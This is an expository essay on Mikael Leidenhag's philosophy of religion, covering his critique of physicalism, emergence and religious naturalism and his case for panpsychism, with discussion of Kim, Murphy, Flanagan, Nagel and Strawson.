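# Mikael Leidenhag on emergence, panpsychism and the limits of physicalism

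## Leidenhag's work and the question behind it

Mikael Leidenhag is a philosopher of religion who asks how conscious, purposeful beings fit into a world that scientists describe in physical terms. A physiologist can trace the movement of an arm from the brain through the nerves to the muscle without needing the words "wanted" or "in order to". Yet people do want things, and they move their arms for reasons. Perhaps the physical account already covers these facts under other names. If it does not, it is hard to say what is missing and how it connects with nerves and muscles.

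Leidenhag argues against physicalism, the view that the physical determines everything there is. He also argues against the theory of emergence, an alternative that many writers on science and religion prefer, which holds that complex arrangements of matter produce new properties such as consciousness. Panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of nature, seems to him better than either.

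Leidenhag took his doctorate at Uppsala University in 2016 with the thesis *Naturalizing God?* and published a book of the same title in 2021. The University of St Andrews' page *Dr Mikael Leidenhag* lists fellowships at the University of Edinburgh (2017–2019) and Queen's University Belfast (2019–2020), after which he came to St Andrews to set up the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, an open-access reference work. Since 2024 he has been a research associate at The Queen's Foundation, a theological college in Birmingham, where he develops grant projects. He remains an academic editor of the encyclopaedia, according to the University of St Andrews' *Research projects*.

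Mikael Leidenhag wrote the 2016 article on the philosopher Nancey Murphy in the journal *Sophia*, and the theologian Joanna Leidenhag wrote the journal's 2019 article on panpsychism and pantheism, the view that God and the universe are one. The University of Leeds page *Dr Joanna Leidenhag* lists panpsychism as one of her fields, so readers need the first name to tell who argued what.

### The positions on mind and matter

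Suppose a man with a headache walks to the kitchen and takes an aspirin. His neurons fire, his muscles contract and his legs move. Philosophers disagree about what the ache is and whether it helps cause these movements.

Physicalists hold that everything that exists is physical or is wholly fixed by the physical. For a reductive physicalist, the headache is certain activity in the brain, much as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. Non-reductive physicalists agree that the brain fixes the headache, so that the man could not feel different without some difference in his body (philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience). But they deny that "pain" is just another name for one type of brain state, since an octopus has a very different nervous system and may be in pain all the same. The claim that one mental state can occur in such different physical systems is called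 multiple realizability.

Dualists think mind and matter are different kinds of thing. Someone who believes the soul outlives the body is a dualist, and on that view it is the soul that feels a headache and somehow moves the legs. Milder dualists accept only one kind of thing, the living body, but think it has both physical and mental properties, and they don't explain the mental properties in terms of the physical ones.

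Emergence can be weak or strong, and the difference matters a great deal for Leidenhag's argument. In weak emergence, a whole has properties that nobody could have predicted from its parts, though the parts may fully account for them. In *Christianity and Religious Naturalism*, Leidenhag borrows an example from the biologist Ursula Goodenough: a water molecule is nothing but one oxygen and two hydrogen atoms, but water molecules can freeze together into a snowflake, whose shape is surprising even though it is made only of those molecules. In strong emergence, the whole has new properties with causal powers that its parts do not account for. If the headache is strongly emergent, it helps to move the man's legs, beyond anything his neurons do by themselves. This influence of a whole on its own parts is called downward causation. Leidenhag notes that thinkers who lean towards strong emergence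 typically treat such a causal role as the test of whether an emergent property is real.

A physicalist can easily accept the snowflake, because only strong emergence is a rival to physicalism. The Dutch philosopher of religion Willem Drees, a physicalist, openly accepts it. He holds that emergence and reduction do not conflict, since complex things may need new concepts even where physics covers everything they are made of.

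Panpsychists, finally, hold that mind or experience is a basic and widespread feature of nature. An electron would have an extremely simple form of experience, without thoughts or headaches. The man's headache would then arise in a brain whose smallest parts already had some form of experience. It is hard to explain how these small experiences could add up to one man's headache, a difficulty known as the combination problem.

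### Why a philosopher of religion takes up the mind

Leidenhag came to these positions through a religious movement called religious naturalism. Naturalism is the view that nature is all there is, or that nothing outside nature acts in it. A naturalist need not be a physicalist. Religious naturalists add that nature deserves a religious response. Leidenhag (2018) writes in *Religious Naturalism* that they look for a position between a secular naturalism "which rejects any meaning in nature" and a supernaturalism that puts the meaning outside it.

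Their case against traditional belief draws largely on science. Drees argues that physics reveals a tight web of lawful processes with little room for a God who acts. The theologian Gordon Kaufman objects that a creator would be a mind that existed before matter, whereas in the evolutionary account minds appear billions of years after matter. Many religious naturalists also have an ecological motive. They blame older religion for treating the earth as a resource for human use, and hope that people who hold nature sacred will take better care of it.

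The philosophy of mind therefore matters a great deal to some of them. Stuart Kauffman, a theorist of biological complexity (not to be confused with Kaufman), complains that reductionism turns agency, meaning and value into illusions, which leaves little in the world to revere. So he looks for agency in very simple organisms. To swim towards glucose, a bacterium has to tell more glucose from less, and a mistake can be fatal. Kauffman and the theologian Philip Clayton conclude that the bacterium is an agent in a minimal sense, and Kauffman thinks meaning and "ought" enter the universe with such agents.

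Loyal Rue makes a related claim about purpose. Biologists explain a trait by what it did for survival and reproduction, and Rue thinks such explanations already presuppose that living things have goals. In his view, natural selection explains how organisms change, but not why goal-seeking things exist at all. Donald Crosby goes further than either and makes nature as a whole the object of religious devotion, because he sees it as the source of life and of every human good. He too relies on novelty in nature, on levels of organization that "bring into existence new kinds of being". Leidenhag returned to Crosby in *Does Naturalism Make Room for Teleology?* (2019), which discusses him alongside the philosopher Thomas Nagel and asks whether a naturalist can believe in teleology, a direction towards ends in nature itself.

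Charley Hardwick shows what religion looks like without these commitments. Hardwick is a Christian theologian and a strict physicalist who holds that only the basic objects of mathematical physics exist, and God is not among them. For him, "God exists" expresses a way of seeing one's life, as a gift and as open to the future, and refers to nothing in the world. A person could live by that, but it is much less than Kauffman or Crosby want. The process theologian David Ray Griffin found the religious beliefs in Drees's version so minimal that they almost vanish. Bishop and Perszyk (2025), in *Religious Naturalism*, approach the question differently but reach a similar judgement, that a strictly scientific naturalism has room only for what they call "thin" religiousness.

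Even real minds and values are not enough to make nature sacred. Leidenhag points out that an atheist could accept every emergent property on Kauffman's list and feel no inclination to use religious language, and Kauffman concedes that logic does not require it. Kauffman recommends the word "God" because it may help people to orient their lives. Rue once called the shared ecological myth he was proposing a lie, though a noble one. Leidenhag therefore asks religious naturalists whether their picture of nature has room for mind and value and, separately, whether anything religious follows if it does. The rest of his work on the mind develops from the first of these questions.

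### The argument of *Naturalizing God?*

Religious naturalists speak of persons, reasons and values, so they need to explain what in nature makes such talk true. Leidenhag (2021), in *Naturalizing God?*, calls this a metaphysical grounding problem. He sorts religious naturalists into two camps and argues that neither can explain this.

Leidenhag calls Drees and Hardwick monistic naturalists. They believe that there is one kind of stuff and that physics is the final authority on it. Drees claims that all entities consist of the same constituents and that physics gives the best available description of those constituents. Hardwick holds that there is no difference without a physical difference. Both concede that biology, psychology and ordinary speech have concepts that physics lacks, and that explanations in those terms can stand on their own.

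That concession makes the label "reductive", which Leidenhag also uses for them, a little imprecise. Hardwick denies that other domains are identical to physics, which by the usual classification puts him close to non-reductive physicalism. Leidenhag answers that the concession covers only words and explanations, and that the two remain reductionists about what exists. His argument therefore has to work against non-reductive physicalism as well, or it fails against the more careful half of the views it targets.

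According to the 2016 thesis, monistic naturalism cannot account for agency, intentionality or semantic normativity. Agency is the capacity to do things, as opposed to having things happen in one. Intentionality is the "aboutness" of thought. A belief can be about Paris, but it is hard to see how a clump of cells could be about anything. Semantic normativity is the fact that words have right and wrong uses. A child who calls a fox a dog has made a mistake. A full physical record of the case would contain the sound waves, the child's brain and the fox, but it would be hard to find the mistake in it.

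Griffin had already made a version of this charge against Drees, who writes of "moral effort" and "rational reflection" while holding a theory that, Griffin thinks, rules them out. Leidenhag sees a similar tension in Hardwick. A physicalist can reply that reducing something does not abolish it. Heat did not stop being real when physicists identified it with molecular motion, and moral effort may be just as real and just as physical. For meaning, some physicalists appeal to evolution. They say that a frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies, so it makes an error when it responds to a pellet, and that this gives error a physical basis. Rue would answer that a "function" in this sense already assumes a goal. The dispute is over whether natural selection can supply a standard of right and wrong or only presupposes one, and Leidenhag's argument requires that it only presuppose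 one. He does not always state his conclusion equally strongly. In the thesis he writes "cannot account for", while in the encyclopaedia article he takes a milder position that is easier to defend, asking physicalists to show how they can keep the ordinary picture of persons and so avoid "what looks like a contradiction".

The other camp, the pluralistic naturalists, includes Kauffman, Rue, Crosby, Goodenough, Kaufman and the theologian Karl Peters. They too believe that only nature exists, but they think it has many levels, which they usually explain through emergence. Crosby prefers the word "pluriverse". Leidenhag finds this view more promising because it allows mind and value to be real features of the world with effects of their own. But he thinks that causal powers not supplied by the physical parts would have to belong to something non-physical, so the view seems to invite dualism.

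The two camps thus face opposite problems, and the dilemma predates this debate. An entry in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology quotes the philosopher Barry Stroud, who observed in 1996 that naturalists feel pressure to include more and more in "nature" until the word no longer has a definite meaning. If they keep it strict instead, they come under pressure to distort or deny the facts about human beings that they set out to explain.

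Leidenhag then looks for a solution, first among other kinds of naturalism. Liberal naturalists hold that nature includes things the natural sciences do not describe, such as reasons and values. He objects that it is then unclear why anyone should prefer their account of what exists to a non-naturalistic one. He makes the same objection to agnostic naturalists, who withhold final judgment on what exists, because someone who does not know what is fundamental cannot rule out God. He rejects pragmatic naturalism because it reduces philosophical questions to agreements among speakers about how to talk.

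The objection to the agnostics also applies with some force within the movement. Drees thinks that science leads to "limit-questions" that no scientist could answer, such as why there is a physical world at all. In his earlier work, Kaufman held that our concepts of God and the world are both constructions of the mind. Leidenhag asks how much agnosticism of this sort is compatible with naturalism, and he suggests that both men may be better described as religious agnostics than as naturalists.

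Panentheists believe that the universe is in God and that God is more than the universe. Many of them hope to explain divine action without miracles by saying that God moves the world roughly as a mind moves its body. Leidenhag (2015), in *Is Panentheism Naturalistic?*, argues that this account does not avoid dualism, and that the naturalism panentheists adopt undermines the idea of God acting in the physical world at all. The comparison with mind and body doesn't help much if how a mind moves a body is itself in dispute. He also considers the philosopher Fiona Ellis, who tries to join naturalism and theism, and finds it unclear what is still theistic about the result.

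That leaves panpsychism, which Leidenhag judges the most promising framework for the metaphysics and ecological ethics of religious naturalism. He is comparing views to decide which one religious naturalists should adopt, so someone with no wish to revere nature could accept much of the book and still want a separate argument that panpsychism is true. Leidenhag's complaint about liberal naturalism applies here too, because panpsychists also need a reason to prefer their view to dualism or theism, and the failure of other forms of naturalism is not such a reason.

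Panpsychism would also weaken one of the arguments that led people to religious naturalism. Kaufman gave up the idea of a creator because mind came so late in the history of the universe. But if even the simplest matter has some experience, then only complex minds came late. That would remove one of Kaufman's reasons for dismissing a creator, though it would not show that there is one.

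## Why he thinks emergence does not rescue physicalism

Emergence appeals to people who want a wholly natural world that still contains minds. In *The Relevance of Emergence Theory in the Science–Religion Dialogue*, Leidenhag (2013) examines two arguments for emergence, one from the unpredictability of life and one from the language of purpose. Much of his later work on the mind builds on the objections he made to these arguments as a doctoral student.

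### The unpredictability of life

Kauffman argues that predicting which organisms evolution would produce would require infinitely many simulations, which no computer could finish. He and Clayton also argue, more fundamentally, that nobody could have listed in advance the functions that living things would come to have. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal flew with them. Usefulness in flight was then one of a feather's countless properties, along with its colour and the sound it made in the wind, and nothing showed that it would be the one that mattered. Kauffman concludes that the living world is more than physics.

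Leidenhag replies that this does not follow, because unpredictability may reflect only the limits of what people know. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, supports his point. Its swing soon becomes impossible to predict, yet it obeys Newton's laws throughout and nobody thinks it has acquired new powers. The argument about functions is harder to dismiss, and Leidenhag grants that it seems to support some kind of emergence. But every step in the history of the feather could be physical even if nobody could have predicted that "wing" would be a useful word.

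He then turns the mystery against the emergentists themselves:

1. Emergent properties are beyond human explanation, which is partly why religious naturalists find them wonderful.
2. If a property is beyond human explanation, nobody can establish that it has causal powers.
3. A property is strongly emergent only if it has causal powers of its own.
4. So anyone who accepts the first premise has no grounds for believing in strong emergence.

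The second premise is doubtful. People knew that aspirin relieved pain decades before pharmacologists found out how. The cosmologist George Ellis proposes a test for downward causation that also doesn't require knowing the mechanism. The test is to change something about the whole and see whether the parts reliably change too. But nobody can change a whole and leave all its parts alone. When a woman changes her mind, her neurons change as well, and the experiment cannot show which of the two changes moved her arm. Leidenhag is right that the evidence leaves strong emergence unproven, but mainly because of this difficulty in separating the causes, rather than because emergence is mysterious.

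### The solar marker

Hardwick gives a good example for the argument from language. Between 950 and 1150 the Anasazi people of New Mexico set up slabs of rock that cast patterns of light as the sun moved. A physicist can explain the patterns from the position of the slabs and the angle of the sun. But she could not tell from these facts that she was looking at a solar marker, because that depends on the role the slabs had in Anasazi culture. Kauffman makes a similar point with the sentence "Lisa has left her house to go shopping". A physicist could describe every movement in the street and still be unable to pick out the ones that make up Lisa's action.

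The argument then runs as follows:

1. No physical description can replace statements about solar markers or shopping trips.
2. If no physical description can replace a statement, the statement is about something more than the physical.
3. So solar markers and actions are something more than the physical.

Leidenhag accepts the first premise and rejects the second. A way of talking can resist translation into physics even though everything it describes is physical. Hardwick, for example, calls the solar marker emergent but is a strict physicalist. The solar marker example also leaves out much of the physics. If a rockfall had produced the same arrangement of slabs, it would not have been a solar marker, but its physical history would also have been different, because nobody would have carried the stones. The builders' aims made the slabs a marker, so whether the marker is wholly physical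 depends on whether those aims are, which studying the slabs cannot settle.

This seems to undercut Leidenhag's later work. In *Naturalizing God* he argues that monistic naturalists fail to account for agency and meaning. But if purposive talk can be irreducible in a wholly physical world, it is unclear why Drees and Hardwick can't keep using it.

The two claims are consistent if translating a statement is different from explaining what makes it true. In 2013 Leidenhag argues that a failure of translation proves nothing about the world. Later he asks what in a physical world could make it true that Lisa has a reason to go out, or that a child has misused a word. One option he leaves open to physicalists in 2013 illustrates the difference. They may say that higher-level causes are epiphenomenal, meaning that they are by-products with no effects of their own. They could then still say that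 Lisa left because she wanted milk, but her wanting it would have had no effect on her movements. The 2013 argument does, however, prevent Leidenhag from counting the irreducibility of purposive language as evidence against physicalism, so he needs a separate argument that nothing physical could supply the purposes.

### Can a whole act on its own parts?

Emergentists usually insist that Lisa's wanting does move her, by downward causation. In his article on panentheism Leidenhag takes over an objection from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of this idea:

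1. A whole exists, and has whatever powers it has, only because of its parts.
2. In downward causation, the whole determines what those parts do and are like.
3. So the whole determines the very things it depends on, and in effect causes itself.
4. Nothing can cause itself.
5. So a whole that depends entirely on its parts cannot exercise downward causation.

If wholes do have such powers, Leidenhag reasons, those powers must come from a reality outside nature. That would violate causal closure, the principle that physical events have only physical causes, and make the emergentist a dualist.

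The charge of self-causation is much weaker when the cause comes before its effect. Suppose a crowd surges, and a moment later a man in the middle loses his footing. The surge depends on where people are now and affects where they will be next, so nothing causes itself. Kim accepts that downward causation over time is not circular, but he still objects to it. His objection, the exclusion problem, rests on the principle that no event can have two complete and independent explanations. The shoves of the man's neighbours fully explain his fall, and the surge adds no further push. In the same way, if Lisa's neurons are enough to move her legs, her wanting contributes nothing to the movement.

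A strong emergentist thinks that neurons in a living brain do things that nobody could derive from the laws governing them separately. She therefore rejects causal closure, and physicalism with it, but not obviously naturalism. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, for instance, holds that some of the world's basic properties belong to composite things. On such a view, laws of nature link certain arrangements of matter directly to new powers, much as other laws link charge to attraction. Leidenhag overlooks this possibility when he infers that if the parts do not supply a power, something outside nature does. He could fairly call O'Connor's view a form of property dualism, but it involves no soul or second realm. It does need evidence, though, and physiologists have not found neurons departing from the ordinary laws of physics.

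### God as the mind of the world

Clayton and the biochemist and theologian Arthur Peacocke extend downward causation to God. Both want to avoid a God who breaks natural laws. Clayton fears that scientists could no longer reconstruct the causes of events if God broke these laws, and Peacocke thinks such a God would seem to have had second thoughts. They rely instead on the panentheists' comparison of God's relation to the world with the mind's relation to the body. Peacocke calls the underlying metaphysics "emergent monism", the view that everything in the world consists of the same fundamental physical entities.

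In 2013 Leidenhag objected that if God is more than the physical world, reality contains two kinds of thing after all. This objection should not trouble Peacocke much, because he openly accepts a dualism between God and the world and rejects only dualisms within the world.

Leidenhag's better objection concerns what happens inside the world. Clayton thinks God may speak to people directly. He calls such events psychological miracles and thinks they are scientifically possible because nobody has found fundamental laws of human behaviour that they would break. Suppose a thought comes to a woman from God while she is praying. If her brain would have produced it anyway, God has done nothing in particular. Otherwise, part of the cause lies in God's mind, and the natural order is not causally closed. Leidenhag raises the same dilemma for Peacocke, who believes God intentionally brings about particular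 events in history. If those events have the same kind of cause as all others, the reference to God explains nothing, and Ockham's razor, the rule against needless assumptions, counts against it.

Leidenhag wants panentheists to give up causal closure and keep God. He points out that they already regard human choices as exceptions to natural law, and that these choices have not put an end to science. He also denies that a miracle must be arbitrary. David Hume imagined Queen Elizabeth I returning from the dead, which would serve no apparent purpose. Leidenhag answers that the resurrection of Jesus would make sense if there were already reasons to think that Jesus was God incarnate. He sees nothing wrong with dualism in theology, so when he says that emergence leads to dualism, he is accusing its supporters of inconsistency.

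In 2015 Mikael and Joanna Leidenhag brought a similar charge against Amos Yong, a Pentecostal theologian who uses Clayton's theory to describe the work of the Holy Spirit. Yong reads the Genesis story of God breathing life into dust as an account of how the human spirit emerged. David Bradnick and Bradford McCall replied that the Spirit works through natural processes over billions of years, so Yong's account needs no supernatural intrusion. They also defended Clayton, arguing that a world made of one basic stuff can contain very different properties that act on one another.

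Leidenhag and Leidenhag (2018), in *The Unsuitability of Emergence Theory for Pentecostal Theology*, answer that an event caused by both God and nature can be understood in three ways. God and nature might each explain it completely, but Kim's exclusion principle rules that out. Divine and natural causation might be the same thing, but then God's action is only another name for nature's, and the result is pantheism. Or each might contribute a part, as an icy road and faulty brakes together cause a crash. The Leidenhags recommend this last view. It makes God one cause among others within nature, a result Bradnick and McCall hoped to avoid.

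But Kim's principle rules out only explanations that are *independent* of each other. Followers of Thomas Aquinas hold that natural causes work because God, the primary cause, keeps them in existence. On this view nature depends on God but God does not depend on nature, so the two explanations are neither independent nor identical. The Leidenhags set this position aside in a note, arguing that two levels of causation are a dualism that Bradnick and McCall could not accept. That is a fair answer to those two, but it leaves other theologians with a fourth option.

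Bradnick and McCall conceded that angels and demons could not emerge from a material base and then live independently of it. They recommended a less robust form of emergence, in which such spirits always depend on a base, perhaps a social or political system. But a demon that depended entirely on a corrupt government, for example, would do nothing the government was not already doing. If it did more, the Leidenhags argue, it would no longer supervene on its base. The theory would then come close to the "emergent dualism" of the philosopher William Hasker, in which a distinct mind arises from the brain.

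### Nancey Murphy's signal

A physicalist who wants thoughts to make a difference has much the same problem. Murphy, a Christian philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary, calls herself a non-reductive physicalist, but she admits in *Is "Nonreductive Physicalism" an Oxymoron?* that "nonreductive" was at first only a placeholder. She could not then adequately explain why, if people are purely physical, their thoughts are not merely the product of the laws of neurobiology.

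Murphy (1999), in *Physicalism Without Reductionism*, tries to avoid reduction by changing the definition of supervenience. The usual definition requires only that there be no mental difference without a physical one. She thinks this makes reduction unavoidable, because one brain event causes the next and the mental events merely accompany them. Her definition adds circumstances, so that a higher property S supervenes on a lower property B if being B *constitutes* being S under circumstance *c*. For example, giving away his possessions constituted goodness in St Francis's circumstances, but the same act might be wrong for a father with a family to feed.

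Murphy's simplest case is a lamp. She agrees with a friend that a light in her window means she is at home. Switching it on is the sending of the message, not its cause, because these are one event under two descriptions. A raised window shade could have carried the same message, so the message is multiply realizable. The friends could also agree that the light means "home" on Mondays and "out" on every other day. The same light would then carry different messages, and Murphy concludes that facts about the light alone do not determine the message. She uses this to argue that not everything about the mind reduces to the brain. Her claim is limited. Counterbalance's *Supervenience and the Downward Efficacy of the Mental*, a summary of another of her essays, describes her as explaining why causal reduction fails "in certain sorts of cases".

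In his 2016 article on Murphy, Leidenhag objects that her examples do not show strong emergence. The lamp example supports his objection. The message can bring a friend to the door, but the light, the friend's eyes and her memory of the agreement are enough to explain why she comes. Murphy has shown that a description of the lamp alone leaves out the message. A physical description that also covered the day of the week and both friends' brains might include it, just as a fuller description of the solar marker would include its builders.

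One can defend downward causation without any new force by treating it as constraint. The electrons in a metal ladder let it conduct electricity, conduct heat and block light. If the ladder touches a power line and kills the man on it, only its ability to conduct electricity matters, and the whole situation determines that it does. Perhaps a person's aims likewise determine which of the brain's many capacities come into play. This avoids self-causation, because the whole determines which of its parts' powers take effect and does not create those powers. But the power line is as physical as the electrons. The example explains why a good account of the accident has to mention more than electrons, and a reductive physicalist could agree with that.

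Leidenhag next objects that multiple realizability is neutral about what exists. If people and octopuses both feel pain, a physicalist can say that their different nervous systems realize the same state, and a dualist can say that those systems affect a non-physical mind in the same way. Neither description shows that pain has causal powers of its own. The objection is sound, but it has limited force against Murphy's 1999 argument, which relies more on circumstances.

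His last objection, that supervenience is incompatible with strong emergence, goes deepest. Leidenhag and Leidenhag use similar reasoning against Bradnick and McCall:

1. If the mental supervenes on the physical, the physical facts fix the mental facts, including what mental states can do.
2. If the physical facts fix what a mental state can do, the physical base already accounts for its powers.
3. A strongly emergent property has powers that its base does not account for.
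4. So no mental property can both supervene on the physical and be strongly emergent.

The second premise depends on what "fix" means. The dots in a newspaper photograph fix the picture in the sense that once they are on the page, there is nothing to add. A law of nature might tie a brain state to a feeling more loosely. Wherever that law held, there would be no difference in feeling without a difference in the brain, but the feeling and its powers would still be additions to the brain. This looser kind of supervenience is compatible with strong emergence.

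Appealing to extra laws doesn't help Murphy. If minds exist only because of such laws, the physical facts do not wholly fix what there is, and physicalism is false. She could settle for saying that thoughts are real but have only the effects their physical basis already has. But she worries that reduction would turn willed actions into the product of blind physical forces, which suggests that she wants more than that. Leidenhag ends the article by proposing that emergence theorists turn to panpsychism.

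### Owen Flanagan and the unexplained remainder

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan defends physicalism without relying on strong emergence. He believes consciousness is real and that science can explain it. He has little patience with "new mysterians" such as Colin McGinn, who think the mind is natural but humans are not equipped to understand it. Flanagan instead proposes a "natural method" of comparing what people report about their experience with what psychologists and neuroscientists find, and adjusting the three accounts until they fit together.

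He applies this approach to an experiment by Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it. The relevant brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before they were aware of intending to move, and this awareness came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle acted. Libet concluded that the brain had started the action unconsciously. Flanagan finds this unsurprising and suggests that the conscious intention could still be the link between the earlier brain activity and the movement.

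Leidenhag (2018), in *The Mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's Normative Mind Science*, objects that such correlations do not explain why any brain activity comes with experience. Flanagan says that some patterns of neural activity produce experience and others do not, and that the story "bottoms out there". Leidenhag considers this a form of mysterianism, and a more pessimistic one than McGinn's, since McGinn at least thinks there is an explanation that a cleverer creature might grasp. He adds that the correlations do not favour physicalism, because a dualist who believes that mind and brain interact would expect them too.

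Flanagan answers that physicalism requires that every event be physical, but not that the physical sciences capture every truth. Leidenhag had granted something very similar about the solar marker. But anyone can see in outline how rocks, sunlight and people's aims add up to a solar marker, while nobody can yet see how the firing of neurons adds up to the taste of coffee. Flanagan's answer shows that physicalism could be true despite this gap, but it gives no reason to prefer physicalism to its rivals.

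Leidenhag is less convincing when he turns to zombies, imaginary creatures that act like people but have no consciousness. Flanagan and Thomas Polger argued that zombies are possible, and Leidenhag infers that the mental does not supervene on the physical. But the sentences he quotes concern creatures that *behave* as we do, and intelligent creatures that might have evolved without consciousness. Such creatures could have brains quite unlike ours. Only an unconscious creature physically identical to a conscious one would be a counterexample to supervenience.

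Flanagan also hopes to base an account of the good life on the science of the mind. He compares a child's moral learning to training a sonar device to tell rocks from mines, and he judges moral views by how well they work in practice. He accepts that this leads to a moderate relativism, yet he also writes that "everyone has a right to flourish". Leidenhag asks what in Flanagan's physical world supports this universal claim. The sonar comparison does not help, because the rocks and mines exist before the training starts, while Flanagan would still have to show that there are moral facts for the child to detect.

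Leidenhag had been friendlier to pragmatism in 2013, when he advised religious naturalists to treat their religious statements as adopted for their good effects, such as better care for ecosystems. The two positions are compatible, because someone who calls nature sacred for practical reasons need not claim to have discovered anything, whereas Flanagan says that moral learning yields objective knowledge.

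## His case for panpsychism

If minds are real, and neither reduction nor emergence explains how they came to exist, perhaps matter was never entirely mindless. Leidenhag takes this argument from two earlier philosophers, Thomas Nagel and Galen Strawson. Joanna Leidenhag (2020), in *How To Be a Theological Panpsychist, but Not a Process Theologian*, calls it the genetic argument and gives it four premises:

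1. Minds and experiences are real.
2. They do not reduce to anything non-mental.
3. Everything in nature is, at bottom, of one kind.
4. Mind cannot emerge from wholly mindless matter as a brute fact, with nothing in the matter to account for it.
5. So mind is a basic feature of nature.

### From real minds to minded matter

The claim that experience is real looks like the safest of these. Strawson (2006) says in *Realistic Monism* that nothing is more certain. Daniel Dennett concedes that people seem to have a rich inner life but denies that this shows they do. Strawson answers that such seeming is already experience. Dennett could reply that the seeming is only a judgement, which a creature might make sincerely and wrongly, but it is hard for someone with a toothache to believe that they are only judging themselves to be in pain.

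Nagel's version of the argument in *Panpsychism* (1979) needs the more specific claim that mental states belong to the physical organism. He suspects that this claim is the weakest point in his argument. When a mouse is frightened, it does not seem to him that a small material object is frightened. He keeps the claim because he does not believe in souls and cannot think what else the fear could belong to.

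Nagel argues against reduction by appealing to points of view. An alien with senses unlike ours could learn everything about the brain of a woman drinking coffee, but not what the coffee tastes like to her. He concludes that even a complete physical description would not imply what it tastes like to her. Many physicalists reply that she and the alien know the same brain state in different ways. Leidenhag can't easily dismiss this reply, because he made much the same point about the solar marker.

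Strawson's comparison with water helps him more. A single water molecule is not liquid, but once we learn that the molecules slide past one another, we can see why a glass of water is. Nobody has an explanation like that for experience. Critics often point out that life once seemed just as inexplicable. Strawson asks them to imagine a machine that copies a child atom by atom. Scientists could explain how the copy breathes and grows, but not why it feels anything. The two problems do differ in this way, though a better physical theory might one day explain experience too.

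Part of the dispute is about the word "physical". Nagel counts a property as physical only if scientists could infer it from physical observations alone, and he thinks they would never infer consciousness that way. Richard Double (1983), in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical*, replies that if mental and non-mental properties have a common source, that source may well be physical.

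Nagel uses a thought experiment to support the claim that nature is of one kind, which rules out souls. Suppose some matter arrives from another galaxy and grass grows in it. A cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of the matter ends up in her child's brain. Since any matter could become part of a thinking being, Nagel infers that all matter has whatever properties this requires. That inference is a little too quick. The same few types of particle occur everywhere, so the matter could still become part of a thinking being if only electrons had the special properties. Strawson admits that, strictly, he has shown only that some basic entities involve experience. He would "bet a lot" against such a deep division in nature, but he offers no proof.

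The premise about brute emergence is the hardest to establish. Strawson thinks that if a whole emerges from its parts, something about the parts must make it what it is, and that anything else would be magic. Nagel similarly thinks that causes must necessitate their effects. Given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure has to boil when it gets hot enough. If brain processes cause experiences, they must necessitate them too, and no known property of neurons would do that. So he infers that the matter in neurons has undiscovered properties.

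An emergentist such as O'Connor can answer that a basic law links certain arrangements of matter to experience. Strawson allows that there may be no reason why the fundamental particles have the properties they do. If some facts about particles need no explanation, it isn't obvious why a law about brains must have one. Strawson calls brute emergence a miracle, but a miracle breaks the laws of nature, and brute emergence would follow one. Nagel more candidly grants that a person can accept such laws, and says only that he does not believe the world is like that. In *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, Joanna Leidenhag traces the rejection of emergence to the principle of sufficient reason, on which everything has an explanation, or to a narrower principle about causes. Anyone who holds the full principle will also want an explanation of why matter has experience.

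Panpsychism is more economical than strong emergence. The panpsychist treats experience as an unexplained fact at the fundamental level of nature, where everyone has to accept some unexplained facts anyway. The emergentist needs extra laws that apply only to complicated things such as brains, which didn't exist for billions of years. This is a reason to prefer panpsychism if simple experiences can account for complex ones, but it doesn't make strong emergence impossible.

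Strawson takes a point from the astronomer Arthur Eddington that also makes panpsychism seem less strange. Physicists know atoms through readings on instruments, which show how atoms behave but not what they are in themselves. The only matter anyone knows from the inside is a living brain, and that matter has experience. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that matter is of a kind inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. He was right that physicists have not shown atoms to be mindless. But brains are very unusual matter, so they are poor evidence of what other matter is like.

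In 1979 Nagel himself added panpsychism to a list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem. He also warned against arguing by elimination, since nobody can be sure they have thought of every possibility.

### Emergence with a panpsychist base

Leidenhag ended his 2016 article on Murphy by proposing that emergence and panpsychism should be combined. Complex minds could still emerge through evolution, but from matter that already had a subjective side. Evolution would then have produced new forms of mind, not mind itself, and their emergence would look more like that of water from water molecules.

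Leidenhag thinks some emergentists are already close to panpsychism. Kauffman and Clayton find agency in very simple molecular systems, and he compares them with the panpsychist D. S. Clarke, who attributes mentality to natural things that are unified enough to maintain themselves. But the resemblance to panpsychism is slight, because Kauffman and Clayton's conditions for agency are physical, such as reproduction and having a boundary, and they do not claim that molecules are conscious.

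Leidenhag's question to Murphy also applies to the combined theory. Suppose Lisa decides to go shopping. If the tiny minds in her brain supply all the power of her decision, the decision is not strongly emergent. If it has further powers, the whole is acting on its parts, and his objections to downward causation apply again. Giving up strong emergence would be more consistent, but would leave him with the combination problem.

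His view is close to David Ray Griffin's "panexperientialism", but he declines the label because he finds Griffin too focused on experience. He suggests that the subjective side of nature may include various phenomenal properties, or aspects of qualia (the felt qualities of things, such as the redness of red). But he explains qualia as "subjective experiences", so it is hard to see what he gains by avoiding Griffin's word. In *Naturalizing God?* he describes panpsychism as the view that every physical entity has an experiential dimension.

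Panprotopsychists, one of two groups of panpsychists that Joanna Leidenhag (2022) distinguishes in *Panpsychism and God*, attribute to the basic entities only properties that are not experiences but can give rise to experience. Strawson objects that this just renames the problem, because it leaves unexplained how experience comes from what is not experience. Mikael Leidenhag looks for a position between stronger and weaker versions of panpsychism, but if every physical entity has an experiential dimension, the basic entities already have experience itself.

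### Purpose before life

Crosby agrees with Leidenhag that purposes are real and that reductionists cannot account for them. But Crosby calls himself a radical materialist and holds that purposes arose only when matter became complex enough. In the 2019 article, Leidenhag raises four problems for this view.

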